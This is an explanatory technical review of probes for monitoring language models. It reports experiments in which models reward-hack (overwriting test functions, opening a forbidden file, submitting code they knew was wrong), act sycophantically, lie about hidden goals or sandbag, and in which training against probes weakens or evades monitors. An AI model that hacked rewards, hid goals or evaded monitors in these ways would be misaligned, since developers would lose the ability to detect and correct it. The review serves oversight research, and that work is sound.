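- A random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all.
- A direction fitted to shuffled labels shows what the fitting procedure produces when there is nothing to find.
- A direction for a related property, such as coding skill, shows whether the effect is specific.
- A separate test of ordinary ability shows whether the model still works.

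The controls are also noisy. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's steering test on a correctness probe, most of the apparent effect came from the random control direction performing poorly.

Removal can also leave part of the property behind, so that the model seems not to use it when it does, or damage other properties, so that the model may seem to use a property it doesn't. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found a tradeoff between these two errors in all the leading methods it compared. Methods that switch a property to a different value were more reliable than those that remove it. Linear removal can also miss a nonlinear code like the one in Fel and colleagues' toy networks.

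Jayabahu used the truth probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals to steer the model that had learned to lie to its rival every time. Pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical activation's length had no consistent effect in tests of 1,000 conversations each. But because the model never answered rivals truthfully to begin with, the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers. A small push might fail to overcome such a strongly trained habit even if the probe's direction affects whether the model lies.

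A confident probe reading is also not evidence that the measured state strongly influences behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes probes for language models' failures on medical tasks. Across individual cases, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

### A probe that mixes used and unused features

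The probe in the example with a and b combined a number the model used with one it didn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in a truth probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

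Tiwari and colleagues then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice of answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed several sets of features from the activations to compare the sets' effects.

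| What they removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that ranked high for both | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed only half as many answers. A developer who judged which features the model uses from the probe's weights alone would have picked the wrong ones.

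The third row is more reassuring because the features that contributed most to the score also had a large effect on the answers. These may not be the best-aligned features, because alignment does not depend on how active a feature is, and a feature that is nearly always zero contributes little to the score. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so this probe measured something that the model used.

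The 16 shared features in Tiwari and colleagues' study seem to have influenced how readily the model answered "True", rather than whether it lied. Removing them on a set of 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements to begin with, so most changes could only go in one direction. The study covers one layer of one model, and a one-word reply is much simpler than an agent's series of actions.

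### Three capacities that appear before hacking

Beigi and colleagues tested for use in reward hacking itself, with the 14-billion-parameter coding model that they rewarded on incomplete tests (the proxy) and checked against complete ones. During training, they tracked three capacities:

- Correctness self-assessment means judging whether a program solves the task.
- Proxy recognition means predicting whether the incomplete tests would accept it.
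- Exploit reasoning means identifying how a wrong program could pass.

Their "direct probe" is misleadingly named, because it is a set of questions put to the model, not a classifier on its activations. They show the model a task and a finished program and ask, for example, whether the program would pass a limited set of tests. Two other language models then grade the written answer from 0 to 5. This elicited score measures what the model can write when asked.

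In the answers to the questions, the capacity for self-assessment crossed a fixed threshold at about step 27, followed by proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. Separate activation probes for the three capacities gave the same order, with onsets at about steps 22, 43 and 96.

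A combined elicited score also helped to predict hacking. This score is the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model's answers received at least 4 for all three capacities. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score.

A capacity can appear early without being a cause, and the order in which the capacities appeared partly reflects how Beigi and colleagues measured them. They applied the same threshold to three different grading scales. On the self-assessment scale, a clear verdict also earns credit even if it is wrong. At step 40, after self-assessment had crossed the threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong.

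### Removing the directions

Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Beigi and colleagues used the model at step 200 to compute a difference-of-means direction for each capacity, comparing questions where its answer was graded at least 4 with questions where its answer was graded at most 1. They read the activation just before the model began its answer. On new examples, the three directions had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. Because the labels are grades of the answer that follows, the directions may partly reflect what the model is about to write, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task.

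Removing all three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, and adding them raised it. Removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or a direction for coding success reduced hacking less. When there was no evaluator to exploit, removing the three directions lowered coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44.

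This is good evidence that the directions influence hacking, because neither general damage nor a loss of coding skill explains the whole effect. However, removing them also reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests and some of the complete ones, and increased ordinary failures, so the directions don't simply control whether the model cheats or is honest. Beigi and colleagues therefore don't regard the removal as a clean remedy.

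The model also kept hacking. Its hack rate reached about 65% in training, so a 26-point fall from that level would leave about 39%. If the model can hack without these directions, a low reading along them cannot rule out hacking.

### Hacking that stops while the skill remains

An agent can also behave well while a measure linked to hacking stays high. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 0.40 and its combined elicited score was 0.74, and trained each copy with a different reward. When they rewarded one copy for passing the complete tests, its hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but its elicited score stayed near 0.73.

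After 80 steps, they switched this copy back to the incomplete tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 when training started from the original model.

The high score is less alarming given that an honest code reviewer should also do well on these questions. They ask the model to find a flaw in a program that somebody else supplies, and the question about exploits even describes the kind of flaw to look for. The score measures whether the model can recognise a hack, and training on the complete tests gave the model no reason to lose that skill. The score also comes from written answers, so it doesn't show that an activation probe's reading would have stayed high.

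Hacking could have returned quickly because the skill survived and made hacks easy to relearn. But the model was also still hacking in 3% of its answers, so about 22% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one hack for training to reinforce. The original model may have had to discover its hacks first.

Another copy, which Beigi and colleagues trained on random rewards, could help separate these explanations. Its elicited score fell to about 0.15, although 4% to 7% of its answers still looked like hacks. If this copy also returned to hacking within about 20 steps, the surviving skill would not be needed to explain the speed. However, they tested how quickly hacking returned only in the copy trained on the complete tests.

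Comparisons between models also show that the skill and the behaviour can vary separately. At the end of training on the incomplete tests, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B both hacked 48% of the time, but their elicited scores were 0.82 and 0.62 respectively.

A probe can also give a good reading when the model behaves badly. In the sorting problem from the same study, the model at step 140 acknowledged that its trick did not sort anything, then submitted it. A developer who wants a model to recognise its own errors might use a probe to check that it does. That probe could give a good reading at step 140, because the model recognised its error, even though this did not stop it from cheating.

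### Sycophancy that stays readable

Fel and colleagues deliberately separated reading from influence, with a good result. They wanted to stop OLMo 3 from becoming more sycophantic during preference training, and filtering the data had barely helped. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answers to multiple-choice questions when challenged.

They first used steering to find a direction that affected this behaviour. The best one was the difference of means between replies that apologised and gave in, and replies that stood firm. Steering along it could move the rate of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%. A random direction also lowered the rate, but only to 43%.

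Fel and colleagues then added the Gradient × Input penalty from the Waterbirds experiments to the preference training, which used DPO. Here it penalises the model when its preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one depends on the sycophancy direction. They recomputed the direction during training so that the penalty would still apply to it if it moved.

With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's usual benchmark gains. Results were similar for OLMo models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. The same penalty had made the background hard to read at the last layer in Waterbirds, but in a DPO run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC for sycophantic replies fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe still classified the replies perfectly.

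The perfect score is limited evidence that the probe measured the model's tendency to give in, because the probe could have simply recognised the wording of the replies. The test used 96 pairs of replies written from the same small set of templates that Fel and colleagues used for the refitted probe's training examples. The probe was applied only to the words before the answer letter, such as an apology or a refusal to change the answer. The direction in this run also came from the model's own replies rather than the scripted ones used in the steering test.

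It is also unclear how the model became less sycophantic. Fel and colleagues replaced five consecutive blocks of the ordinary DPO model with the same blocks from a model trained with the penalty. The best choice of blocks, ending at or just after the layer with the penalty, gave 76% of the full reduction in sycophancy. Replacing single blocks after that layer had no effect. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require later layers to respond differently to the same activations. The earlier layers may instead have changed what they passed on when a user objected. Repeating the steering test on the trained model would help show whether the later layers rely less on the direction, because if they do, a push of the same size should change fewer answers.

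Reducing a concept's influence on behaviour was useful in this case because the concept was sycophancy. If training instead caused a model to submit programs it recognised as wrong, by weakening the effect of that recognition on its behaviour, a probe could still detect the recognition.

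## Training on probe scores while keeping a working monitor

Fel and colleagues used a sycophancy direction in training and could still read sycophancy from the model afterwards. Some AI safety writers argue that developers should never train on such signals, because a monitor used in training may stop working. Others argue that the risk depends on how training uses the signal. Experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters now provide some evidence on this question.

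### The case for a ban and the case against it

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Interpretability techniques, which include probes, are methods for finding out how a model produces its outputs. Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process behind it or on the technique that reveals the process. Developers need that technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to satisfy it.

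The blog post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this rule alongside an earlier argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The post offers a qualified defence of such training, but its author grants that the practice deserves its bad reputation.

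Baker and colleagues (2025) warned of a similar problem with the reasoning that some models write before they answer. If training penalises reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, a model may learn to misbehave without revealing it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites this work as evidence that models can learn to evade a monitor of their reasoning.

Training only on outputs can teach a model to produce outputs that merely look good. Libon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that this could be harder for the model when the objective depends on its internals. Wehner and Fritz give honesty as an example, since a reader often cannot tell from an answer whether the model is lying.

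Fel and colleagues add that keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that monitoring will keep working. For instance, ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes gives a model no incentive to keep its written reasoning legible. They also argue that evasion takes specific forms, such as re-encoding, and that a suitable probe can detect each form they studied.

The case for banning training on probe scores is strongest when developers use the same probe for training and monitoring. If they monitor with a different probe, they need to know how much training on the first makes the second less reliable. The case also assumes that training will change the probe's reading more readily than the behaviour, which may be true of only some training methods.

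### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues trained two models that usually comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its tendency to refuse. They trained each model through a harmfulness probe for 50 steps. In each step, the model answered 16 prompts and the probe gave every token in the answers a score z, with positive scores indicating harm. Each token added max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, so a token scoring 0.8 added 1.8, and one scoring −1 or lower added nothing. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point on harmless prompts.

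With a frozen probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. Libon and colleagues had a language model judge the answers to 100 harmful prompts and measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run with a frozen probe stayed above 0.40. Within the first few steps, the activations for harmful and benign answers had both shifted towards the probe's safe side. The two groups were still separable, but the probe now scored the harmful answers as safe, much as in the worked example with eight programs.

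Libon and colleagues then updated the probe after each training step. They ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the current model and continued fitting the probe to the new activations. A shift that affects all answers equally now lowers the loss only briefly, because the labelled answers shift too and the probe's boundary follows them.

Updating the probe greatly reduced harmfulness. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method, the harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, at the best checkpoints among those that stayed useful on other tasks. Libon and colleagues found that fitting a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well as updating the old one.

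The method also improved honesty in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 with several per layer. The answers stayed coherent, and the model more often challenged false premises.

In the harmlessness experiments, the models at the selected checkpoints explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model interpreted "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The probe loss pushes the model away from activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

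To test monitoring, Libon and colleagues fitted a new linear probe to each trained model. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each probe's AUROC was within 0.03 of the starting model's, ranging from 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and from 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The largest loss on any other dataset was 0.06, where one Mistral model fell from 0.97 to 0.91. They reported results from the best layer in each case, so a monitor at a fixed layer might do worse.

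A new probe worked just as well on the models that had remained harmful. On models trained against a frozen linear probe, its AUROC was 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 on models trained against an updated one. A probe can therefore still detect a concept whether or not training has fixed the behaviour. The test answers came from an existing dataset, so these figures measure how well the trained model's activations separate the examples in that dataset, not how many of the model's own harmful answers a probe would catch.

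### Peeking at a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested the same question on reward hacking, using an agent based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The agent played a version of Countdown, the puzzle Yeung and Ramaswamy used, and read the available numbers from one file. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and included an instruction not to open a second file, which held the target itself.

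The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct equation on the first attempt, slightly less on later attempts (0.85 on the fourth, for example), and 0 if it failed. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of episodes in which the agent opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe-based penalty from the reward. They took the probe's highest score on any token in each episode and compared it with the scores of the other 31 episodes in the group. An episode one standard deviation above the group's average lost up to 0.4. They computed the score in three ways: from the agent's own activations without gradients, from the same activations with gradients, and from a larger frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, that read the agent's text.

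All three versions nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. A penalty based on a random direction didn't help. "Honest" here means only that the agent didn't open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so an agent could also earn full reward by learning this pattern.

The change carried over to a chess task without further training. Fel and colleagues gave the agents 512 puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move. The starting model opened the file in 30% of episodes, the agent trained with ordinary GRPO on Countdown in 99%, and the agents trained with a probe penalty in at most 0.4%. The starting model solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. The agents trained with a probe penalty solved 48% to 60% honestly when the penalty used their own activations, and 71% when it used the frozen model's.

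All three penalties fixed the behaviour, but they affected the original probe differently. Fel and colleagues measured the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of forbidden actions it flags and the share of permitted actions it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates, balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients flowed through the probe, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every checkpoint.

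A smaller drop can still matter. A probe that never raises a false alarm would miss 4% of forbidden actions at a balanced accuracy of 0.98, 20% to 26% at 0.90 to 0.87, and 86% at 0.57.

These results don't show probe readings diverging from behaviour in the trained agent, because it had nearly stopped cheating. Fel and colleagues tested the probe on episodes written by the starting model. The danger would come if further training brought the cheating back while the developer still relied on the old probe. In this task, a developer could catch the agent without the probe by searching its log for the name of the forbidden file, so the experiment can't show how the method would work on cheating that leaves no such record.

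### Harmfulness and the original probe

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues reused the models, data and KL penalty from Libon and colleagues' harmlessness tests to compare training through a probe with using a score as a reward. To compute the reward, a frozen copy of the starting model processed the policy's answers, and a difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe answers gave the score. The policy had no other reward, so only the KL penalty protected its useful abilities.

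The table compares the best checkpoint of each method. To qualify, a checkpoint had to keep 95% of the starting model's benchmark performance and answer at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. The third column uses different safe prompts that were not used to select checkpoints.

| Training | Harmfulness (Mistral, Llama) | Other safe prompts answered | Original probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
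| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen copy's reward nearly eliminated harmful answers and preserved the original probe, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The increase was large for Mistral, which went from answering 91% of these requests to 67%.

When gradients flowed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, with little difference between runs where Fel and colleagues updated the probe during training and runs where they kept it fixed. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers as safer than safe ones, while new linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.04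 higher than linear ones, so there was little sign of information encoded in a form that linear probes could not detect.

Shifting every answer's probe score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot explain this fall in AUROC. The frozen probe in Libon and colleagues' experiment may therefore have failed first because all the scores shifted, and later because it no longer ranked the answers correctly. A developer could fix the first failure by moving the threshold, but would need a new probe after the second.

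Gradients through the probe seem to have caused most of the damage. When Fel and colleagues used the same kind of probe as a reward, without passing gradients through it, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. In a more direct test, they took a training run that otherwise left the activations alone and added a loss with gradients through the original probe. The probe's AUROC then fell from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama. Training with DPO on a text judge's preferences, which Mowshowitz's rule would allow, left the probe's AUROC at 0.86 to 0.87, but reduced Mistral's harmfulness only to 0.25.

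Moving the monitor to another layer would not have solved the problem. The loss used layer 19, but its gradient also changed earlier layers, so the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The rotation of the harmfulness direction was also a poor warning sign. The direction rotated by up to 62 degrees in Mistral when gradients passed through the probe and by about 50 degrees under the frozen copy's reward, but in the second case the original probe kept working.

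The loss used to train through the probe also had a gap. Fel and colleagues excluded any token whose activation was more than twice as long as the starting model's median. Training gradually made activations longer, until some tokens passed this limit and no longer counted. A low loss could then mean that harmful tokens had been excluded.

The behavioural comparison may overstate the frozen copy's advantage, because Fel and colleagues tried more settings for its reward than for the gradient method and ran each setting once. The difference-of-means direction also accounts for some of the improvement. When they used other probes on a frozen copy of Llama, harmfulness at the selected checkpoints was 0.05 to 0.27 instead of 0.01.

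### Which probe counts as the monitor

Libon and colleagues conclude that models trained against probes can still be monitored. Fel and colleagues find that the same method ruins the original probe as a monitor. These findings are compatible, because Libon and colleagues count a newly fitted probe as the monitor, while Fel and colleagues test both the original probe and a new one. In both sets of experiments, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness after training.

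A developer that keeps using the old probe after training on its scores could miss most of the behaviour the probe was meant to catch. Refitting the probe would probably keep it useful, at least in settings like these. This is easy for harmfulness because the same labelled answers can be run through each new model. It would be harder for a hack that first emerged during training, because no one can label examples of it until some other check has found it.

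The experiments support Mowshowitz's warning about training with gradients that flow through a probe. They give less support to a ban on every use of probe scores, because the original probe mostly kept working when its score was used only as a reward, and the training still changed the behaviour. However, the researchers knew which examples were harmful and could measure the behaviour directly. The ban is meant mainly for cases where developers can't do that and wouldn't notice if the monitor failed.

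### Longer training against a frozen copy

A probe can keep working as a monitor after its score has stopped being a good reward. Fel and colleagues continued training against the frozen copy for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But answers to harmful prompts had become long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the 256-token limit.

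When asked to write a defamatory article about a president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer, condemned illegal activities and urged everyone to do what is right. Llama produced phrases about legal and ethical guidance that no longer formed sentences. Mistral's answer rate on safe prompts had fallen to 40%, and Llama's to 58%.

As with the stock phrases in Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, training had produced text that scored well. This time the unwanted behaviour did disappear, but training damaged the model's other behaviour. The two readings a developer might watch, the probe's accuracy and the harmfulness score, still looked good. Fel and colleagues suggest limiting such drift with a KL or length penalty, although these runs already had a KL penalty.

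Harmfulness also depended on how the reward distributed penalties within an answer. Each token received its own harm score plus a discounted share of the scores after it. When an attacker had already written the opening of a compliant answer, short horizons of about one or two tokens worked best. Typical harmfulness was 0.05 to 0.12 with these horizons and 0.33 to 0.47 with a horizon of about 100 tokens. Fel and colleagues think a long horizon spreads the penalty over the whole opening, including words the model didn't choose. The horizon had no effect on the original probe.

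### Hallucination and toxicity

The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues also used a frozen copy, and the policy showed no obvious sign of gaming it after 360 steps. They multiplied the probe's score by ratings of whether a correction was readable and on topic, so a high probe score alone could not produce a large reward. The trained 12-billion-parameter model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors simply by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, a larger model chose the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time.

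Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes worked on the trained policy's own activations. They had the model write 32 corrections or retractions for each suspected error and used the probes to choose one. The success rate was essentially the same whether the activations came from the policy or the frozen copy. This suggests that the probes still ranked the options well, but the comparison used only one training run and did not test a fixed threshold.

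Training never rewarded the policy for lowering the scores of the probes that initially looked for errors. On the trained policy, these probes caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues don't report the same figures for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether training caused any of the misses. They conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probes, but accept that more optimisation could change this.

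Wehner and Fritz compared two uses of toxicity probes on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In the first, the untrained model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe chose the least and most toxic replies to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. A baseline used a text classifier to choose the pairs instead. The table shows the results on 100 new comments. "Separate probes" are ones that Wehner and Fritz fitted before training but did not use to choose the pairs.

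| Labels for DPO | Toxic replies | Training probes: AUROC | Separate probes: AUROC | Refitted probes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The starting model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three versions reduced toxicity. Surprisingly, the probes worked better after training on probe labels than on the classifier's labels, which involved no interpretability technique. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO creates an incentive to preserve the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. But a model trained on the classifier's labels also has to separate toxic from non-toxic replies, so this explanation is incomplete. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the measurements as noisy.

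In their other experiment, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty backpropagated through the probe discouraged toxic activations. Without the penalty, 38% of replies were toxic, compared with 35% with it, a difference too small to show that the penalty worked. The training probe's AUROC was 0.974 without the penalty and 0.942 with it, and a refitted probe reached 0.973.

This loss is much smaller than the one in Fel and colleagues' experiments, so gradients through a probe do not always destroy it. A weak penalty could explain both the small loss and the small change in behaviour. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered all the scores without changing their order. If so, a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

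### Penalties and screening

Developers can also turn a probe's score into a yes-or-no flag. They might then subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer, or exclude flagged answers from the update. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares these methods on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained for 200 steps on 992 coding problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, which an answer could overwrite with one that always passed. Without intervention, the model learned to do this in about 100 steps and hacked 79% of new problems.

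The researchers tried several monitors with three training runs each. A perfect monitor, which had access to the true result, reduced hacking to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. A linear probe also held the hacking rate at about 0% in all three penalty runs, but the model learned to hack in one of the three screening runs. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

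Screening is weaker because it removes the reward for a hack without making the hack less likely. It didn't remove some answers that solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests, so training continued to reinforce overwriting. If a monitor flags more than half of all answers, the few hacks it misses also have more influence on training because fewer answers remain. Fel and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the file-peeking task, where removing episodes with peeking from the update prevented peeking in only one of three runs.

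A penalty can also be too small. In the coding task, a correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and a flagged answer kept only the 0.5. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of hacks. The average hack then earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest answer that fails the tests earns only 0.5, so hacking still earns more on problems the model can't solve. This happened in one run with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. If the penalty were 4 points, the average hack would earn −0.1. But a correct answer flagged by mistake would then earn −0.5 instead of 3.5, which could discourage good solutions.

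The probe was 80% accurate during the penalty runs, yet it prevented hacking more reliably than the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. Each penalty run contained at most three successful hacks among about 51,000 answers, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms, which may explain the result. Its accuracy is therefore almost useless for estimating how many hacks it would have missed, and the comparison doesn't show that the probe detected some early sign of hacking.

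In the runs where the agent learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. The drop could be due to evasion, but accuracy can also fall because hacks become more common. A monitor that clears 95% of honest answers and catches 60% of hacks is 95% accurate when there are no hacks and 77.5% accurate when half the answers are hacks, though neither rate has changed. Two runs gave more specific evidence of evasion. In one probe run, the hacks the probe missed contained more comments, some of which misdescribed the code. In a run with a language model as the judge, answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong.

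*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports clearer evidence of evasion in the same model on a similar coding task. The model learned to exploit systematic flaws in probes and language model judges, even highly accurate ones. Monitors that gave the model more information to learn from suppressed hacking better, but the model also evaded them more often. Monitors designed around these findings reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two other tasks, medical chat and biography writing.

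### Measured effects of each design

The last column gives the result for the probe as it was before training, without refitting.

| Design | Model and task | Effect on behaviour | Original probe after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through a fixed probe (Libon and colleagues; Fel and colleagues) | 7–8 billion parameters, harmful requests | Harmfulness stayed above 0.40 | AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 |
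| Gradient through an updated probe (Fel and colleagues) | Same | Harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.16–0.19 | AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.52–0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, 50 updates (Fel and colleagues) | Same | Harmfulness fell to 0.01, with more refusals of safe requests | AUROC 0.84–0.85 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, 400–1,000 updates (Fel and colleagues) | Same | Harmfulness 0.01, but answers became repetitive moralising | AUROC 0.85–0.86 |
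| Penalty with gradients (Fel and colleagues) | 9 billion, file-peeking | Peeking nearly stopped | Balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 |
| Penalty without gradients (Fel and colleagues) | Same | Peeking nearly stopped | Balanced accuracy 0.87–0.90 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, with checks on readability and topic (Prasad and colleagues) | 12 billion, hallucination | The policy itself made about 10% fewer errors | Chose corrections about as well as on the frozen copy |
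| Probe labels for DPO (Wehner and Fritz) | 1 billion, toxicity | Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14–15% | AUROC 0.98–0.99 |
| Gradient through a fixed probe during imitation (Wehner and Fritz) | Same | 35% toxic replies, against 38% without the penalty | AUROC 0.94, against 0.97 without the penalty |
| Penalty for flagged answers (*Steering RL Training*) | 4 billion, coding | Hacking about 0%, against 79% with no intervention | 80% accurate during training, with almost no hacks to catch |
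| Screening of flagged answers (*Steering RL Training*) | Same | One of three runs learned to hack | Missed many hacks in the run that failed |

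## What probes detect that checks on outputs miss

Many hacks are easy to find without a probe, as in the file-peeking task or when the code overwrites the tests. For monitoring, a probe is worth having only if it catches hacks that the available output checks miss, or catches the same hacks with fewer resources.

### When activations carry extra information

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a limit on what activations can add. Let T be the transcript, meaning everything the model has read and written so far, and let h be an activation. Let Y be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model. If the transcript settles the question, then

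I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

Some questions, such as whether a program overwrites its tests, can be answered fully from the transcript, so the model's activations can't reveal anything more about the answer. If Y is the answer and h is the activation, the uncertainty about Y that h removes, I(Y; h), is at most the initial uncertainty, H(Y), and the transcript already removes all of that.

Other questions also depend on the model's weights. Suppose two models both write "I have no hidden goal", but one learned such a goal in training. If each model is equally likely to have written the sentence, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one did, and the transcript removes none of it. The activations can remove up to the whole bit because they depend on the weights.

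*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two versions denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It was a small neural network that read many tokens and layers, making it much more complex than a linear probe.

The results varied across eight such models. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five, but only 0.63 for one that had learned to underperform at maths. Another model promoted a fictional company only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, a good probe reading in one context is weak evidence of what the probe would show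 in another.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also got this information without reading activations, by asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Like activations, these probabilities depend on the model's weights, so they can also distinguish models that write the same text.

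Earlier detectors did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) trained 13 models of 27 billion parameters to hide something. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained lies. A language model judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding. Seven of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models came from this set. Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger training set may explain their better results, but the scores aren't directly comparable because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't count errors caused by a poorly chosen threshold.

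These experiments concern lying about a goal. A question closer to reward hacking is whether a model gave an answer because of a hint in the prompt. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect this from the activations of models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, although the transcript was inconclusive. English descriptions of the same activations, written by a second model, contained little of this information. The true labels came from rerunning the model without the hint, so a behavioural test was available here too.

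The limit also does not account for how easily a reader can find the evidence. A reviewer may overlook a hack in thousands of lines of code even when the code contains everything needed to recognise it, and a probe could still help them find it.

### Hacks that show in the code

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, and the policy learns to copy it. A probe might detect the copying almost perfectly, but a short program that compares the answer with the number in the prompt would do at least as well, without needing labelled examples or access to the model.

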